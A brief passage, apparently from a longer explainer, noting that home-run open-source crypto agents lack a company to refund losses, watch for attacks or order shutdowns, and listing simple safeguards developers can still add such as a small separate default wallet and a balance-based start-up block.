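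Many crypto agents are open-source programs that people run at home, with no company to pay refunds, watch for attacks or order a shutdown, so even careful developers can't meet most of the conditions. They can still make a small separate wallet the default, block the program from starting if the wallet holds a large balance, and state clearly that nobody will repay a loss.
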